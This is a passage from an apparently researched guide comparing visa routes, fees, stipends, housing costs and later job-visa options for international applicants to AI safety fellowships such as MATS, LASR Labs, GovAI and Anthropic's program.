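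Anthropic sponsors visas for staff but not fellows, probably in part because fellows aren't its employees. When it announced the pilot in 2024, Anthropic said that fellows "will not be officially employed by Anthropic", and a company's usual work visas are for its own employees. Employment status can't be the whole explanation, because neither a J-1 nor a GAE visa requires the fellow to be an employee. Constellation supports J-1 visas for Astra fellows in the same building where it hosts Anthropic's fellows.

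Anthropic could probably host J-1 fellows through an outside sponsor, but it might choose not to because it uses the fellowship partly to find employees, and J-1 visitors are expected to go home afterward. A sponsor might object to a program that leads so many participants to jobs with the host. No program has given this as a reason for not hosting J-1 fellows.

Visa requirements don't explain the location rule, because Anthropic also excludes applicants who would work remotely from a city like Bangalore and need no visa from any of the three countries. The most likely reasons are tax and employment law, since paying people in many countries means learning many sets of rules, and Anthropic already has benefits that vary by country. Secrecy is a less likely reason, because fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, and the postings set no nationality requirement for people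 who already have work authorization.

The duties of a visa sponsor could deter any program from sponsoring fellows. In Britain, the Home Office can withdraw the license of a sponsor that neglects its reporting duties. Losing the license would do more harm to a company that also needs it for its own employees. A small nonprofit has less to lose but may have no staff who know the rules. Both points are inferences, and they apply less to a program that pays an outside sponsor to do most of this work.

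Short lead times are a more obvious obstacle. For its January 2026 cohort, Constellation planned to send acceptances on November 6 and start on January 5. That left 60 days, just over the eight weeks a J-1 visa may take. Anthropic's January 2027 cohort has a tighter schedule. Its application deadline is October 18, about eleven weeks before the start of January, and Anthropic has to assess and interview applicants in that time.

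But Anthropic's other cohorts have had more time between the application deadline and the start date. Applications for May and July 2026 closed on January 12, at least fifteen weeks before the first fellows started. Anthropic can also accommodate some fellows outside the usual cohort dates, so someone whose visa arrives late may still be able to take part. Short lead times make sponsorship harder, but LASR supports visas with a lead time about as short as Constellation's.

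Cost is a weak explanation for Anthropic's visa policy and a better one for the policies of small programs. At the 2026 rates, a fellow on Anthropic's safety track received about $65,000 over 17 weeks, plus up to about $60,000 for computing. If a visa cost $5,000 in fees and legal help, it would add about 4 percent to that total. The same amount would be about a quarter of the £15,000 that LASR Labs gives each participant for living expenses, though LASR still supports visas.

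Programs also have to spend staff time setting up the arrangement, whether one fellow uses it or fifty. Pivotal has about 25 fellows per cohort, and MATS sends only some of its fellows to London, so both would spread that work over few people. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, so if it wanted to sponsor them, it could spread the work over far more people than LASR can.

### The case for sponsoring

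A program that sponsors visas can choose from more people. Without sponsorship, it may be unable to accept a strong researcher in São Paulo or Berlin, even one who would have placed first in the cohort. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to do research than about credentials, but its work authorization rule excludes people for reasons unrelated to research. Its 2024 announcement also called a diversity of perspectives important for developing safe AI. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the fellowship, but it is also a reason to sponsor visas.

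The rule also favors people who have studied or worked in one of the three countries. These people are more likely to have met safety researchers already, so the program may be missing the newcomers it would help most.

A selective program can usually replace an applicant who can't attend with someone nearly as strong, unless the project needs rare knowledge. For example, GovAI lists China studies among the relevant areas of expertise, and some of the people who know Chinese AI policy best will be Chinese citizens living in China.

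Visa sponsorship makes an applicant's nationality less of a barrier but doesn't remove it. A J-1 sponsor in Berkeley can help an Indian applicant but normally can't bring in a Nigerian from Lagos or an Iranian from Tehran, because of the US entry bans. A British sponsor could try to bring in all three. A program that wants the widest possible pool of applicants would probably gain more from joining a UK GAE scheme than from adding J-1 support.

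### How many fellows are foreign, and how many offers are lost?

Programs publish very little about their fellows' nationalities. The best available figure comes from MATS, which says roughly half of its fellows are international, but this doesn't show how many needed a visa. International fellows could include both a Chinese doctoral student already at Stanford and someone who had never left Brazil. Anthropic gives its total number of fellows and Pivotal Research reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts, but neither gives a breakdown by nationality.

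We found no count of offers lost to visa problems for any of these programs, though an older retrospective could contain one. Programs could easily publish this figure, since they know which offers fell through and usually why. It would still understate how many people visas exclude, because people who read that a program can't sponsor them often won't apply.

### Four applicants

In the cases below, all four applicants have offers from every program and already do AI safety research full-time, as the Visiting Fellowship requires.

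- The Indian citizen lives in Bangalore, has a bachelor's degree from an Indian university and has no right to work abroad.
- The German citizen lives in Munich, has a master's degree from a German university and has never lived in Britain or North America.
- The Nigerian citizen is in the third year of a doctorate in computer science in the United States. She has an F-1, has no OPT permit and hasn't earned an American degree yet.
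- The Iranian citizen lives in London with indefinite leave to remain, which is permanent permission to live and work in the UK. He has no second passport.

"Yes" means that the program offers a route and the applicant appears to meet its conditions. An officer could still refuse the visa.

| Program | Indian in India | German in Germany | Nigerian on an F-1 in the US | Iranian settled in the UK |
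|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Berkeley | Yes, with a J-1 | Yes, with a J-1 | Uncertain; MATS doesn't mention CPT | No |
| MATS, London | Uncertain; needs a visit visa | Uncertain; would enter as a visitor | Uncertain; needs a visit visa | Yes |
| Astra | Yes, with a J-1 | Yes, with a J-1 | Yes, if her university approves full-time CPT | Probably, from LISA |
| Visiting Fellowship | Probably, with a B-1 | Probably, on ESTA for up to 90 days | Uncertain; depends on her university | No |
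| Anthropic | No | No | Uncertain; depends on CPT or OPT | Yes, in the UK |
| LASR Labs | Yes, with a GAE visa | Yes, with a GAE visa | Yes, with a GAE visa, but she may be unable to return to the US | Yes |
| GovAI | Yes, with a temporary work visa | Yes, with a temporary work visa | Yes, with a temporary work visa, but with the same risk | Yes |
| Pivotal | Uncertain; needs a visit visa | Probably, as a visitor | Uncertain; needs a visit visa | Yes |
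| ERA | Uncertain; no route named | Uncertain; no route named | Uncertain; no route named | Yes |

The Indian applicant's best options are programs that arrange a visa. She could still lose her place at LASR if its sponsor also holds a license to sponsor students, because she might then need security clearance, which takes too long for a January start. She would become eligible for Anthropic's program if she won a place in the British ballot for young Indian graduates, but she can't count on winning. Renata's results would be much the same, except that she could travel to London without a visit visa and couldn't enter the ballot.

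The German can visit both countries without a visa, but he can't join Anthropic's program because visa-free visits don't include permission to work. UKRI's *Right to work in the UK* explains that European citizens who have started jobs in the UK since January 2021 need a visa or status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which was mainly for people who lived in the UK before the end of 2020. If he had lived in London in 2019 and obtained that status, he could take any of the British places, including one with Anthropic.

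For programs he would attend as a visitor, entry depends on whether a border officer accepts him as a researcher. His current research job helps, but *Six-month visa*, a guide from Glasgow Caledonian University, calls for a job at an academic institution overseas, as Cambridge and Oxford do, though perhaps only for longer visits. Someone employed by a nonprofit wouldn't meet that condition. He would also have little time to spare in Berkeley, since the Visiting Fellowship normally lasts at least three months and ESTA allows 90 days.

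Which programs the Nigerian student can attend depends mostly on her university. The entry ban makes a J-1 unrealistic for her, so CPT is her safest option, and Astra is the only program in the table that explicitly accepts it. Anthropic might accept CPT as full-time work authorization, but CPT is tied to a particular host, and someone would have to act as host if Anthropic doesn't employ her. An approved OPT permit would be simpler. USC Viterbi recommends the Anthropic program especially to students who graduate in December, but a Nigerian graduate's OPT application could be on hold when the cohort starts in January.

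If she went to London and the US visa in her passport had expired, she would need a new one to return to her doctorate, and the ban would normally keep her from getting it. She should talk to her university's international office before she accepts a place at LASR or GovAI. If she already had a degree from one of the American universities on Britain's High Potential Individual list, she could apply for that visa, which would open Anthropic and MATS's London office to her without sponsorship.

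The Iranian has more certain options than the German, although his passport is far less useful for travel. He has permanent permission to work in Britain, so he can attend any London or Cambridge program, as well as Anthropic's. GovAI may ask some candidates to undergo background checks or sanctions screening, depending on the role and the law, so he should allow time for that. Astra's London desks are for fellows based in the UK, which he is, but the program is mainly in Berkeley, so he should confirm that he could spend all five months in London.

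The programs he could attend would change with his immigration status. DavidsonMorris says partner and Graduate visas also allow work without a sponsor, so either would be enough if it lasted through the program. With a Student visa, he would probably lose the Anthropic place and might have trouble with any other full-time program during his studies. If he became a British citizen, the dual-national exemption from the US ban would let him apply for a J-1 visa with his British passport, and he could take the MATS place in Berkeley.

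## What does relocation cost, and who pays?

An applicant who can legally attend a fellowship may still struggle to afford it. The Indian applicant in Bangalore could take a place at MATS in Berkeley or at LASR Labs in London, and both programs would pay for her flights. She would also get free housing in Berkeley, but in London she would have to rent a room and might need much of the money for it before the program paid her anything.

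A three-month move creates costs in two places. In the new city, a fellow pays for insurance, a furnished room, a deposit and any meals the program doesn't provide, on top of the visa. At home, she may still owe rent while she earns no salary. A partner or children can add to both. Programs cover many of the costs in the new city but offer little for those at home.

### Visa fees and the health surcharge

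For a short stay, government fees are small compared with the stipend. These were the main ones in October 2026:

| Route | Visa fee per person | Other government charge |
|---|---|---|
| US J-1 | $185 | $220 for SEVIS |
| US B-1 | $185 | None |
| UK visit, visa-free | £20 for an ETA | None |
| UK visit visa, up to 6 months | £135 | None |
| UK GAE visa | £340 | No health surcharge for 6 months or less from abroad; £1,035 a year for longer visas |
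| UK Youth Mobility, or the similar scheme for young Indians | £340 | £1,552 health surcharge for two years |
| UK High Potential Individual | $1,227 if paid in dollars | £2,070 health surcharge for two years |

The $185 comes from the U.S. Department of State's *Fees for Visa Services*, and the SEVIS fee from the University of Minnesota's *Exchange Visitor Fees*. Britain raised most of its fees on April 8, 2026. The fee for temporary work visas, including GAE, rose from £319 to £340, according to Business Standard's *UK visa fee hike up to 25%*. Copies of the government's GAE guide may still show the old fee. UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* (2014, updated September 2026) lists a newer fee table dated October 8, but Legal 500's *UK Visa Application Fees 2026* (2026) reports that the April rates still apply.

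The British health surcharge gives visa holders access to the National Health Service, and it can cost more than the visa. People who apply from abroad for six months or less are exempt, according to the government's guide, *Pay for UK healthcare as part of your immigration application*, so a LASR fellow whose visa covers only the 13-week program would pay nothing. With a nine-month visa, she would pay for a full year, £1,035. The GAE guide gives the surcharge as "usually £1,035 per year", so a fellow who reads only that guide could budget for a charge she doesn't owe. An exempt fellow should buy insurance, because people who haven't paid the surcharge generally have to pay for hospital treatment.

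Britain's reputation for expensive research visas comes mainly from longer stays. In 2025, Fragomen calculated for the Royal Society that a five-year Global Talent visa cost £5,941 upfront, including the health surcharge. That was more than 20 times the average in 14 other leading research countries. A short GAE visa costs about a seventeenth as much as the Global Talent visa.

In the United States, fellows may also have to pay fees to their visa sponsor. Immi-USA's *J-1 visa fees*, a commercial guide, says that most sponsors charge a program fee and that the amounts vary widely. The University of Minnesota, for example, charges its own departments $560 for each scholar's visa paperwork and lets them recover the money from the scholar. J-1 holders also need health insurance with a deductible of no more than $500. MATS provides J-1 visas but doesn't list insurance, the sponsor's fee or the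 government's fees among the costs it covers, so fellows should ask about all three.

It is unclear whether J-1 applicants also have to pay a new Visa Integrity Fee, which Congress set at $250 in 2025. Boston University's *Visa Integrity Fee* (2026) told scholars in May that it would be due when a consulate issued the visa, on top of the other fees. Earlier in the year, *USA Visa Fees*, published by the visa photo company Visafoto, said the fee was not yet in force, and the State Department's list of fees doesn't include it. Visitors who follow the rules and leave on time could in theory get the money back, but the government hasn't settled how. A fellow would be wise to set aside $250 and check the State Department's website before her interview.

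### What the programs pay

Advertised stipends are hard to compare because some programs provide housing and others don't. The terms below are for the winter 2027 cohorts, except for the latest terms from Pivotal (summer 2026) and the Visiting Fellowship (fall 2026).

| Program | Payment | Per week | Housing | Travel | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $19,200 for 12 weeks | $1,600 | Provided | To and from Berkeley or London | Weekday lunch and dinner |
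| LASR Labs | £15,000 for 13 weeks | £1,154 | Fellows pay | Flights | Food provided |
| GovAI | £12,000 for 12 weeks | £1,000 | None mentioned | Travel support | Weekday lunch |
| ERA | £10,000 for 10 weeks | £1,000 | None mentioned | Expenses covered | During working hours |
| Pivotal | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, for 9 weeks | £667 or £889 | £2,000 towards it for fellows from outside London | Included | Weekdays |
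| Constellation: Visiting Fellowship | No stipend | – | Provided | To and from Berkeley | Weekday lunch and dinner |

MATS also advertises a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical tracks and $8,000 for others. That money is for research, so it doesn't help a fellow pay rent.

"Travel support" is less specific than "flights", so a fellow coming to GovAI from São Paulo should ask whether there is a limit on the amount, though one coming from Paris probably doesn't need to. "Visa support", which ERA offers, could mean help with the forms, payment of the fees, or both.

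### How much is free housing worth?

Average rents for London or Berkeley are a poor guide to what a fellow would pay, because they are mostly based on tenancies of a year or more. A fellow needs a furnished room for about three months, which usually costs more per week than a longer let, and may have to book it from another continent.

Pivotal offers £2,000 "towards housing" in London, or about £222 a week over nine weeks. This is a rough minimum, since "towards" suggests that a room may well cost more.

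The amount of money that the British government requires foreign students to have for living costs is another rough guide. In January 2025, students had to show £1,483 a month in London and £1,136 elsewhere, including rent, according to Nairametrics' *UK to raise visa, ETA, and citizenship fees from April 2026* (2026). These figures are now out of date, and the requirement rises again on November 30, 2026, according to *UK Student Visa Funds Rise on 30 November* (2026). LASR's stipend of about £5,000 a month and GovAI's salary of about £4,000 are both well above even an increased student minimum. Pivotal's standard stipend of about £3,000 is roughly twice the 2025 London figure. A careful fellow could live on any of these, though a student minimum is a low standard for someone used to an engineer's salary.

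MATS and the Visiting Fellowship provide free housing in Berkeley. If a furnished room there costs $1,500 a month, this adds about $4,200 to the value of a MATS place. Fellows also don't have to search for a room in a city they may never have visited.

Free housing can also make a low stipend go further than it seems. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers who bring ideas from other fields to AI safety, offers $3,000 a month and accommodation in Cape Town for its cohort from November 2026 to February 2027. The stipend is less than half of MATS's monthly rate, but it leaves a fellow about $690 a week with no rent to pay. A standard Pivotal fellow who rented a London room for £350 a week would have about £540 a week (about $730 at $1.35 to the pound) left from their stipend and housing payment. Daily expenses may also be lower in Cape Town.

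### One budget for Berkeley and London

Meera, a hypothetical Indian applicant, has offers from MATS in Berkeley and LASR in London. The payments and visa fees below are published figures; the Home Office charges $474 for a GAE visa when applicants pay in dollars. The other costs are assumptions: $25 a week for insurance; $150 a week for transport, her phone and the meals the program doesn't provide; and £350 a week for a London room. We also assume an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound and that both programs pay for her flights in full.

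| | MATS, Berkeley | LASR Labs, London |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the program | $19,200 | $20,250 |
| Visa and SEVIS fees | –$405 | –$474 |
| Trip to the visa appointment | –$100 | –$100 |
| Insurance | –$300 | –$325 |
| Other meals, transport and phone | –$1,800 | –$1,950 |
| Housing | $0 | –$6,143 |
| **Left before tax and costs at home** | **$16,595** | **$11,258** |

LASR pays Meera about $1,000 more than MATS, but she ends up with about $5,300 less, mostly because of rent. If she found a room at Pivotal's £222 a week, she would have about $13,500 left from LASR, and at £500 a week about $8,600. She would have as much left in London as in Berkeley only if her room cost less than £46 a week, which she might manage by staying with a cousin but not by renting.

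GovAI would leave her with less money than LASR would. Its program is a week shorter and it provides only lunch, so with another $75 a week for dinners and the same £350 room, she would have about $7,000 left. She could have less if GovAI's travel support doesn't cover the whole fare from Bangalore. But GovAI offers governance fellows a choice of research topic that neither MATS nor LASR would give them, and $7,000 may be a reasonable price for it.

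Tax could change these results. A US payer may have to withhold tax from a grant to a J-1 visitor. At 14 percent, a common rate, Meera would receive $2,688 less from MATS. She might get some of it back under a tax treaty, or owe tax in India as well. GovAI pays a salary, so it would probably deduct British tax before paying her.

The budget also leaves out Meera's costs at home. Suppose she keeps a flat in Bangalore for $350 a month and gives up a salary of $2,000 a month after tax. Over three months, this costs her about $7,050. Before tax on the stipend, she would still be about $9,500 better off in Berkeley and $4,200 better off in London. Someone who left a better-paid job could easily lose money.

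### Costs that come before the first payment

Meera would finish LASR's program with more money than she started with, but she would first have to pay about $5,300 from her savings. This includes $899 for the visa, the trip to her appointment and insurance. If her landlord asked for a month's rent in advance and a deposit of five weeks' rent, the legal maximum for most tenancies in England, she would need another $4,400. That is more than two and a half months of her take-home pay. She should get the deposit back when she leaves, so it isn't in the budget above, but she can't use that money for three months.

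She would need only about $800 for Berkeley, because MATS provides the room. If she had to buy her own ticket and claim the money back, a $1,000 fare would raise the totals to about $6,300 for London and $1,800 for Berkeley.

A fellow may need savings for a GAE visa even earlier. If LASR made Meera an offer on November 20 and she applied for the visa on December 4, she would have to hold £1,270 for 28 days from around November 6, two weeks before the offer, unless her sponsor guaranteed her first month's costs. She could spend the money on the deposit once she had the visa, but not during the 28 days.

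A refusal could cost Meera part of this money. The US visa fee is non-refundable. In Britain, applicants pay the visa fee and any surcharge when they apply, and get back only the surcharge if the application fails, according to the Migration Observatory's *Q&A immigration fees in the UK*. A short GAE visa has no surcharge, so they would get nothing back. The safest order is to pay for the visa first and commit to a room after the decision. But Meera's decision might not come until around Christmas, which would leave her two or three weeks to find a room for January 11. She could pay for a faster decision where available, but at £500 it costs more than the visa.

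MATS, LASR, GovAI and ERA don't say in their FAQs or calls when they make the first payment. If LASR paid monthly in arrears, Meera would receive her first payment around February 11, about when her second month's rent was due, and would need roughly another $2,000 to be safe. If LASR paid her a third of the stipend on arrival, she could easily cover the second month, but she would still need her own money for the deposit and first month's rent if the landlord wanted them before she moved in.

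Programs could solve most of this problem without raising the stipend. They could book flights directly, have the sponsor guarantee the first month's costs, and pay part of the stipend as soon as the fellow has her visa. They would spend the same money a few weeks earlier. A fellow might withdraw after receiving an advance, but a program with a few dozen fellows can absorb an occasional loss more easily than a recent graduate can find $5,000. Applicants who can't pay upfront should ask for an advance when they get the offer, even if the program doesn't advertise one, because it may still agree.

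### Fellows with children or other people to care for

A fellow who brings her family must pay most visa fees for each person. On a GAE visa, two adults and two children would pay £1,360 for a stay of up to six months. If their visas lasted longer than six months but less than a year, they would also owe £3,622 in health surcharges, for a total of £4,982 due before they traveled. A J-1 holder with the same size family would pay $960 for four US visas and one SEVIS fee, and all four people would need insurance.

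Housing would probably cost them more than the visas. MATS doesn't say whether fellows can bring a partner or children to its free housing, and a family can't share a single rented room in London. If a small flat cost £350 a week more than Meera's room, they would pay £4,550 more over 13 weeks, nearly a third of LASR's stipend. Her partner might also have to give up a salary, and few people could find a job in Britain in time to earn much during a three-month stay, even with permission to work.

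A parent who leaves the family at home avoids these costs but may have to pay someone to do her share of the care. At £15 an hour, 20 hours a week would cost £3,600 over 12 weeks, or 30 percent of GovAI's salary. Someone who looks after a disabled brother or an elderly parent may also have to pay for care, because the relative often can't travel.

MATS, LASR, GovAI and ERA don't list childcare, family housing or a carer's allowance among their benefits. Some carers may be able to use the remote and half-time options at MATS, but MATS reduces the stipend in proportion to hours, so a half-time fellow would receive $9,600 for the 12 weeks. Meera could work half-time from Bangalore without needing a visa or a second home, and $9,600 is more than she earns there in four months. The same amount might not cover rent for a carer in London or New York.

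### Fellows with jobs

People with jobs need leave from their employer and usually some savings. Over a full year, LASR's stipend would come to £60,000, GovAI's and ERA's to £52,000, MATS's to about $83,000 plus housing, and Pivotal's standard rate to about £35,000 plus a housing payment. An engineer who earns £80,000 and takes 13 weeks of unpaid leave to join LASR gives up £20,000 in salary and receives a £15,000 stipend. That £5,000 loss before tax may be worth it if she wants to change fields, especially if her employer will take her back.

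GovAI can sometimes adjust its terms for senior professionals and academics with exceptional profiles. It asks them to email a CV and explain what they need. It doesn't say what it has agreed to before, but a senior civil servant could reasonably ask for a shorter stay or a different start date. If fellows arrive late or leave early, MATS pays them only for the weeks they attend, so a fellow who started two weeks late to finish a project at work would lose $3,200.

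Constellation's Visiting Fellowship has no stipend, so it suits people whose employer will keep paying them while they are in Berkeley. For someone without that support, it would be one of the most expensive options unless Constellation helped with funding. Constellation limits fellows to six months in any two-year period.

### Fellows with leases

A fellow who keeps her home pays for two places unless the program houses her. Someone with an £800-a-month flat in Leeds would owe £2,400 for it during LASR's program, on top of her rent in London. MATS provides free housing, but a fellow still pays for any home she keeps. A Londoner who left a £1,200-a-month flat empty while she was in Berkeley would spend about $4,900 on rent over three months, a quarter of her stipend.

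None of these programs offers to pay a fellow's rent at home. Pivotal comes closest, because its £2,000 goes only to fellows from outside London, who are most likely to be paying two rents. MATS provides housing rather than money for rent, so a fellow who already rents in Berkeley gains little from this. MATS doesn't mention a cash alternative, so she would have to ask about one.

Ending the lease saves money, but a fellow then has to store her belongings and find a new home when she returns. She also loses some evidence of her ties to home. Subletting may avoid both problems if her landlord agrees, because a subtenant covers the rent while the lease stays in her name. However, a fellow with a November offer and a January start has only about two months to find a subtenant.

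## Can a fellow stay for an extension or a job?

Most fellows arrive with permission for the main program only, because they haven't been offered anything longer when they apply. The immigration category they entered under largely determines whether they can stay afterwards. A six-month extension after MATS's winter program would run until about October 24, 2027, and a twelve-month extension until about April 24, 2028.

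The table assumes that she arrives in mid-January and spends the extension in the same country.

| Permission for the main program | Covers 6 more months? | Covers 12 more months? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTA | No | No | 90 days, to about April 18 |
| B-1 | No | No | Usually 180 days, to mid-July |
| J-1 Research Scholar | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
| J-1 Short-Term Scholar | No | No | 6 months |
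| J-1 Intern | Yes | No | 12 months |
| F-1 with new OPT | Yes | Only with the extra 24 months for science graduates | 12 months at first |
| UK Standard Visitor | No | No | 6 months, to mid-July |
| GAE | Yes, if the sponsor agrees | Only on a 24-month scheme | 12 or 24 months |
| New Youth Mobility, High Potential Individual or Graduate visa | Yes | Yes | 18 months or more |

To extend her stay, a J-1 Research Scholar needs only a new DS-2019 from her sponsor, issued before the old one ends. On November 16, 2026, a federal court struck down the rule that would also have required an application to DHS, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026), although the government could still appeal. If she moves to Washington for the extension, her sponsor has to record the new location. She can stay in the country after the visa in her passport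 expires, but if she then flies home for Christmas, she may need another consular interview to return.

A fellow who moves from Berkeley to London needs UK immigration permission, and MATS doesn't help with visas there. A visitor who landed on April 24 could stay until October 24, almost exactly the length of a six-month extension. But six months of funded, full-time work is harder to describe as a visit than twelve weeks. A fellow who starts in London and wants to continue in Berkeley would need a J-1, which takes about eight weeks, but the usual break before the extension is only two weeks.

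Working remotely solves a fellow's visa problem only if she does it from a country where she is legally allowed to live and work. If she stays in Oakland after her J-1 ends, she still needs US permission to live and work there, even if her mentor is in London.

The GAE row mainly concerns fellows at LASR Labs or GovAI who find money to continue their projects. Before their current visa expires, they can apply from inside the UK to stay up to the 12- or 24-month maximum. The sponsor has to support the longer stay, and fellows would owe the health surcharge they avoided by applying from abroad for a short visa.

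### The H-1B lottery and the $100,000 payment

The usual US visa for a professional job is the H-1B. The employer applies for it, and the job normally has to require a degree in a specific field. Most employers share a limit of about 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, set by Congress. They want far more than that, so USCIS holds a lottery. Employers register candidates in March and, from April, file full petitions for those selected. The new employees can start on October 1.

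Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that a December 2025 rule weighted the previously random H-1B lottery by wage level. The government sorts pay for each occupation and area into four levels, and a candidate at the top level gets four entries while one at the bottom gets one. A fellow with a generous offer from an AI company therefore has better odds than in 2025, while a junior researcher on a modest salary has worse odds.

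The timing is bad for winter fellows because registration closes in March, a few weeks before MATS ends, and an employer can only register someone it has a real job for. A fellow who hopes a company will hire her should raise this with it in February, even though her project will be half finished. A fellow whose program ends in December has more time to find an employer before registration opens.

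In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, mainly for people outside the country. A judge voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee* reports that an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the government appeals. But Trump extended the order for another year in September 2026, and a California court blocked it again on September 30.

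Employers therefore don't have to pay the fee now. But National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) warns that DHS intends to collect it if the courts let it. A small employer that hires someone from abroad should ask a lawyer whether it could owe the fee later.

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate charge of $103,265 on every petition that goes through the lottery, including petitions for people already in the United States, whom the 2025 order mostly exempted. The public comment period closed on September 24, and DHS had not issued a final rule when the California court ruled. A large AI company might pay that much for a researcher it badly wanted, but a ten-person startup probably wouldn't.

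### Employers that don't need the lottery

Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit or government research organizations are exempt from the annual H-1B limit, so they can file a petition in any month. The new employee can start once USCIS approves it. The proposed $103,265 fee wouldn't apply to these employers. The order requiring a $100,000 payment has no general exception for nonprofits, so it could affect them again if the government wins its appeal.

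This exemption matters more in AI safety than in most technical fields, because several of the Berkeley employers are nonprofits. METR, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center mainly do research, so they have a good case for it. Each employer still has to prove to USCIS that research is one of its fundamental activities, and a nonprofit that mostly lobbies or makes grants might fail. Anthropic and OpenAI hire through companies that have to use the lottery, so a researcher who moves from METR to Anthropic would normally have to enter the lottery at that point.

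Fellows with a recent American degree can often use OPT to start a job without an H-1B, and science graduates with three years of OPT can enter the H-1B lottery several times. DHS has also proposed charging universities $70,000 for each OPT recommendation and $30,000 for each 24-month extension, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). The proposal has not taken effect, but if it did, few universities would pay that much for a student who is about to leave.

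### The J-1 two-year rule

Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, a green card or an L-1, the visa for transfers within a company. They also can't switch to most other visa categories from inside the United States. This home-residence rule is separate from the two-year wait before a second stay as a Research Scholar, and either can apply without the other.

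The rule applies to people if the US government or their own government helped pay for their exchange, directly or indirectly, if their field is on the State Department's "skills list" for their country, or if they are doctors who come for medical training. The State Department shortened the skills list in December 2024 and took Brazil, India and China off it, so the rule probably doesn't apply to Renata if her money comes from private donors through MATS. A Filipino fellow should check whether the current list includes her field, and a Spanish doctoral student should ask whether a government scholarship that continues during the fellowship would count as government funding.

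The consulate or sponsor usually notes on the visa or DS-2019 whether the rule applies, but these notes can be wrong. A fellow who doubts the note can ask the State Department for an advisory opinion.

Fellows bound by the two-year home-residence requirement can apply for a waiver. The simplest ground is a statement from the home government that it doesn't object. Researchers can also apply on the basis of a request from an interested US agency, likely persecution at home, or exceptional hardship to a spouse or child who is a US citizen or permanent resident. The State Department makes a recommendation and USCIS decides, which generally takes months. The sponsor can't extend the J-1 once the department has recommended a waiver, so a fellow who wants a MATS extension should get her new DS-2019 before then.

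### Skilled Worker visas and switching in the UK

Britain has no visa lottery for ordinary professional jobs, so a licensed employer can sponsor a foreign researcher for a Skilled Worker visa at any time of year. The job must normally be at degree level, and the researcher must have upper-intermediate English. The main obstacle is the salary. Withers' *UK Budget 2026* (2026) puts the minimum at £41,700 in most cases, and the job must pay the official "going rate" for its occupation if that is higher.

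A job paying £52,000 a year, GovAI's rate, would meet the general minimum of £41,700. A job paying £38,000 would not, unless the researcher qualified for a discount, such as the one for people under 26. The government plans to lower the going rates in spring 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Immigration Changes Announced In Autumn 2026 Budget* (2026). The general minimum will stay and rise with wages, so the change will mostly help people in occupations with high going rates, such as programming.

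Visitors can't switch to a Skilled Worker visa from inside the UK, but GAE holders can, because their route isn't among the exclusions in the Home Office's *Skilled Worker caseworker guidance* (2026). Moving between temporary work routes is harder, as Imperial College London warns its staff, so a GAE fellow is better off aiming for a long-term visa. Being able to switch from inside the UK is especially important for Afghans, who are banned from applying for Skilled Worker visas from abroad but not from within the UK.

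A Skilled Worker can currently apply to settle permanently after five years. Ministers are considering raising the standard wait to ten years or more. Time on a GAE visa doesn't lead to settlement, so a fellow's first months in London may not count towards it.

### What a fellowship proves for an O-1 or Global Talent visa

Each country also has a visa for people with unusually strong records, and neither visa has a lottery or an annual limit. The American visa is the O-1, for "extraordinary ability". An employer or agent files the petition, and El Cronista's *Trump administration updates USCIS form* (2026) notes that, starting November 9, 2026, USCIS will reject old versions of the form. The British visa is Global Talent, which a researcher can apply for herself, often without a job offer.

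A scientist who applies for an O-1 without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria. These include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, judging other people's work, nationally recognized prizes and a high salary. An officer then decides whether the whole record puts her among the small percentage at the top of her field.

A fellowship can help with several of these, but the evidence can take months to arrive. A paper that a winter fellow finishes in April could go to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in May and wouldn't normally get a decision until September. Until then she has only a preprint, which an officer may not count as a published article. Her mentor can write a letter explaining why the result matters, but a letter from someone with no connection to her, or evidence that another lab uses her method, would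 carry more weight.

The fellowship itself is weak evidence when presented as a prize, even with an acceptance rate of about 5 percent. A program chooses fellows for work they haven't done yet, and an officer could reasonably see the place as training. The job offer may be more useful, because a high promised salary can meet one of the criteria. For someone with a doctorate, cited papers and some experience as a reviewer, a good fellowship paper might complete the case. A software engineer with one preprint would usually be applying too early.

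The Global Talent visa has four routes for researchers. One is for people who win a fellowship on a list approved by the national academies, and it stays open for five years after the fellowship ends. A short AI safety fellowship qualifies only if it is on that list. Another route is for people who work on a grant from an approved funder. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Talent one visa, four routes to endorsement* requires the grant to be worth at least £30,000 and last at least 24 months. LASR's £15,000 over 13 weeks meets neither minimum, and even a year-long MATS extension would be too short.

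The other two routes suit some fellows better. The first is a research job at an approved institution, which can qualify if it requires a PhD or equivalent research experience, so a fellow hired by a British university has a good chance. For the second, peer review, UKRI asks for a CV and a letter of recommendation but no job offer. Imperial says applicants need a doctorate or equivalent experience and the support of an eminent academic based in the UK. A LASR supervisor at a British university might be able to write that letter, although one thirteen-week project gives them little to write about. Engineers can also apply through a separate route for digital technology, where Renata's earlier career could count for more than her fellowship.

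Access may improve. Lewis Silkin's *Global Talent Expansion* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations joined UKRI's list of approved hosts that year. A London safety nonprofit could ask UKRI to add it to the list, but the researcher would still need a qualifying grant.

### Two job offers in the last week

Suppose Renata is at MATS in Berkeley as a J-1 Research Scholar, and Meera is at LASR in London on a GAE visa. Each gets a job offer on Tuesday, April 6, 2027. The dates below assume that today's rules still apply and nothing goes wrong.

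| Fellow and job | Route | Earliest likely start |
|---|---|---|
| Renata, nonprofit research group in Berkeley | H-1B without the lottery | May 17, 2027 |
| Renata, AI company in San Francisco | H-1B lottery in March 2028 | October 1, 2028 |
| Renata, the same company's London office | Skilled Worker, from Brazil | Mid-May 2027 |
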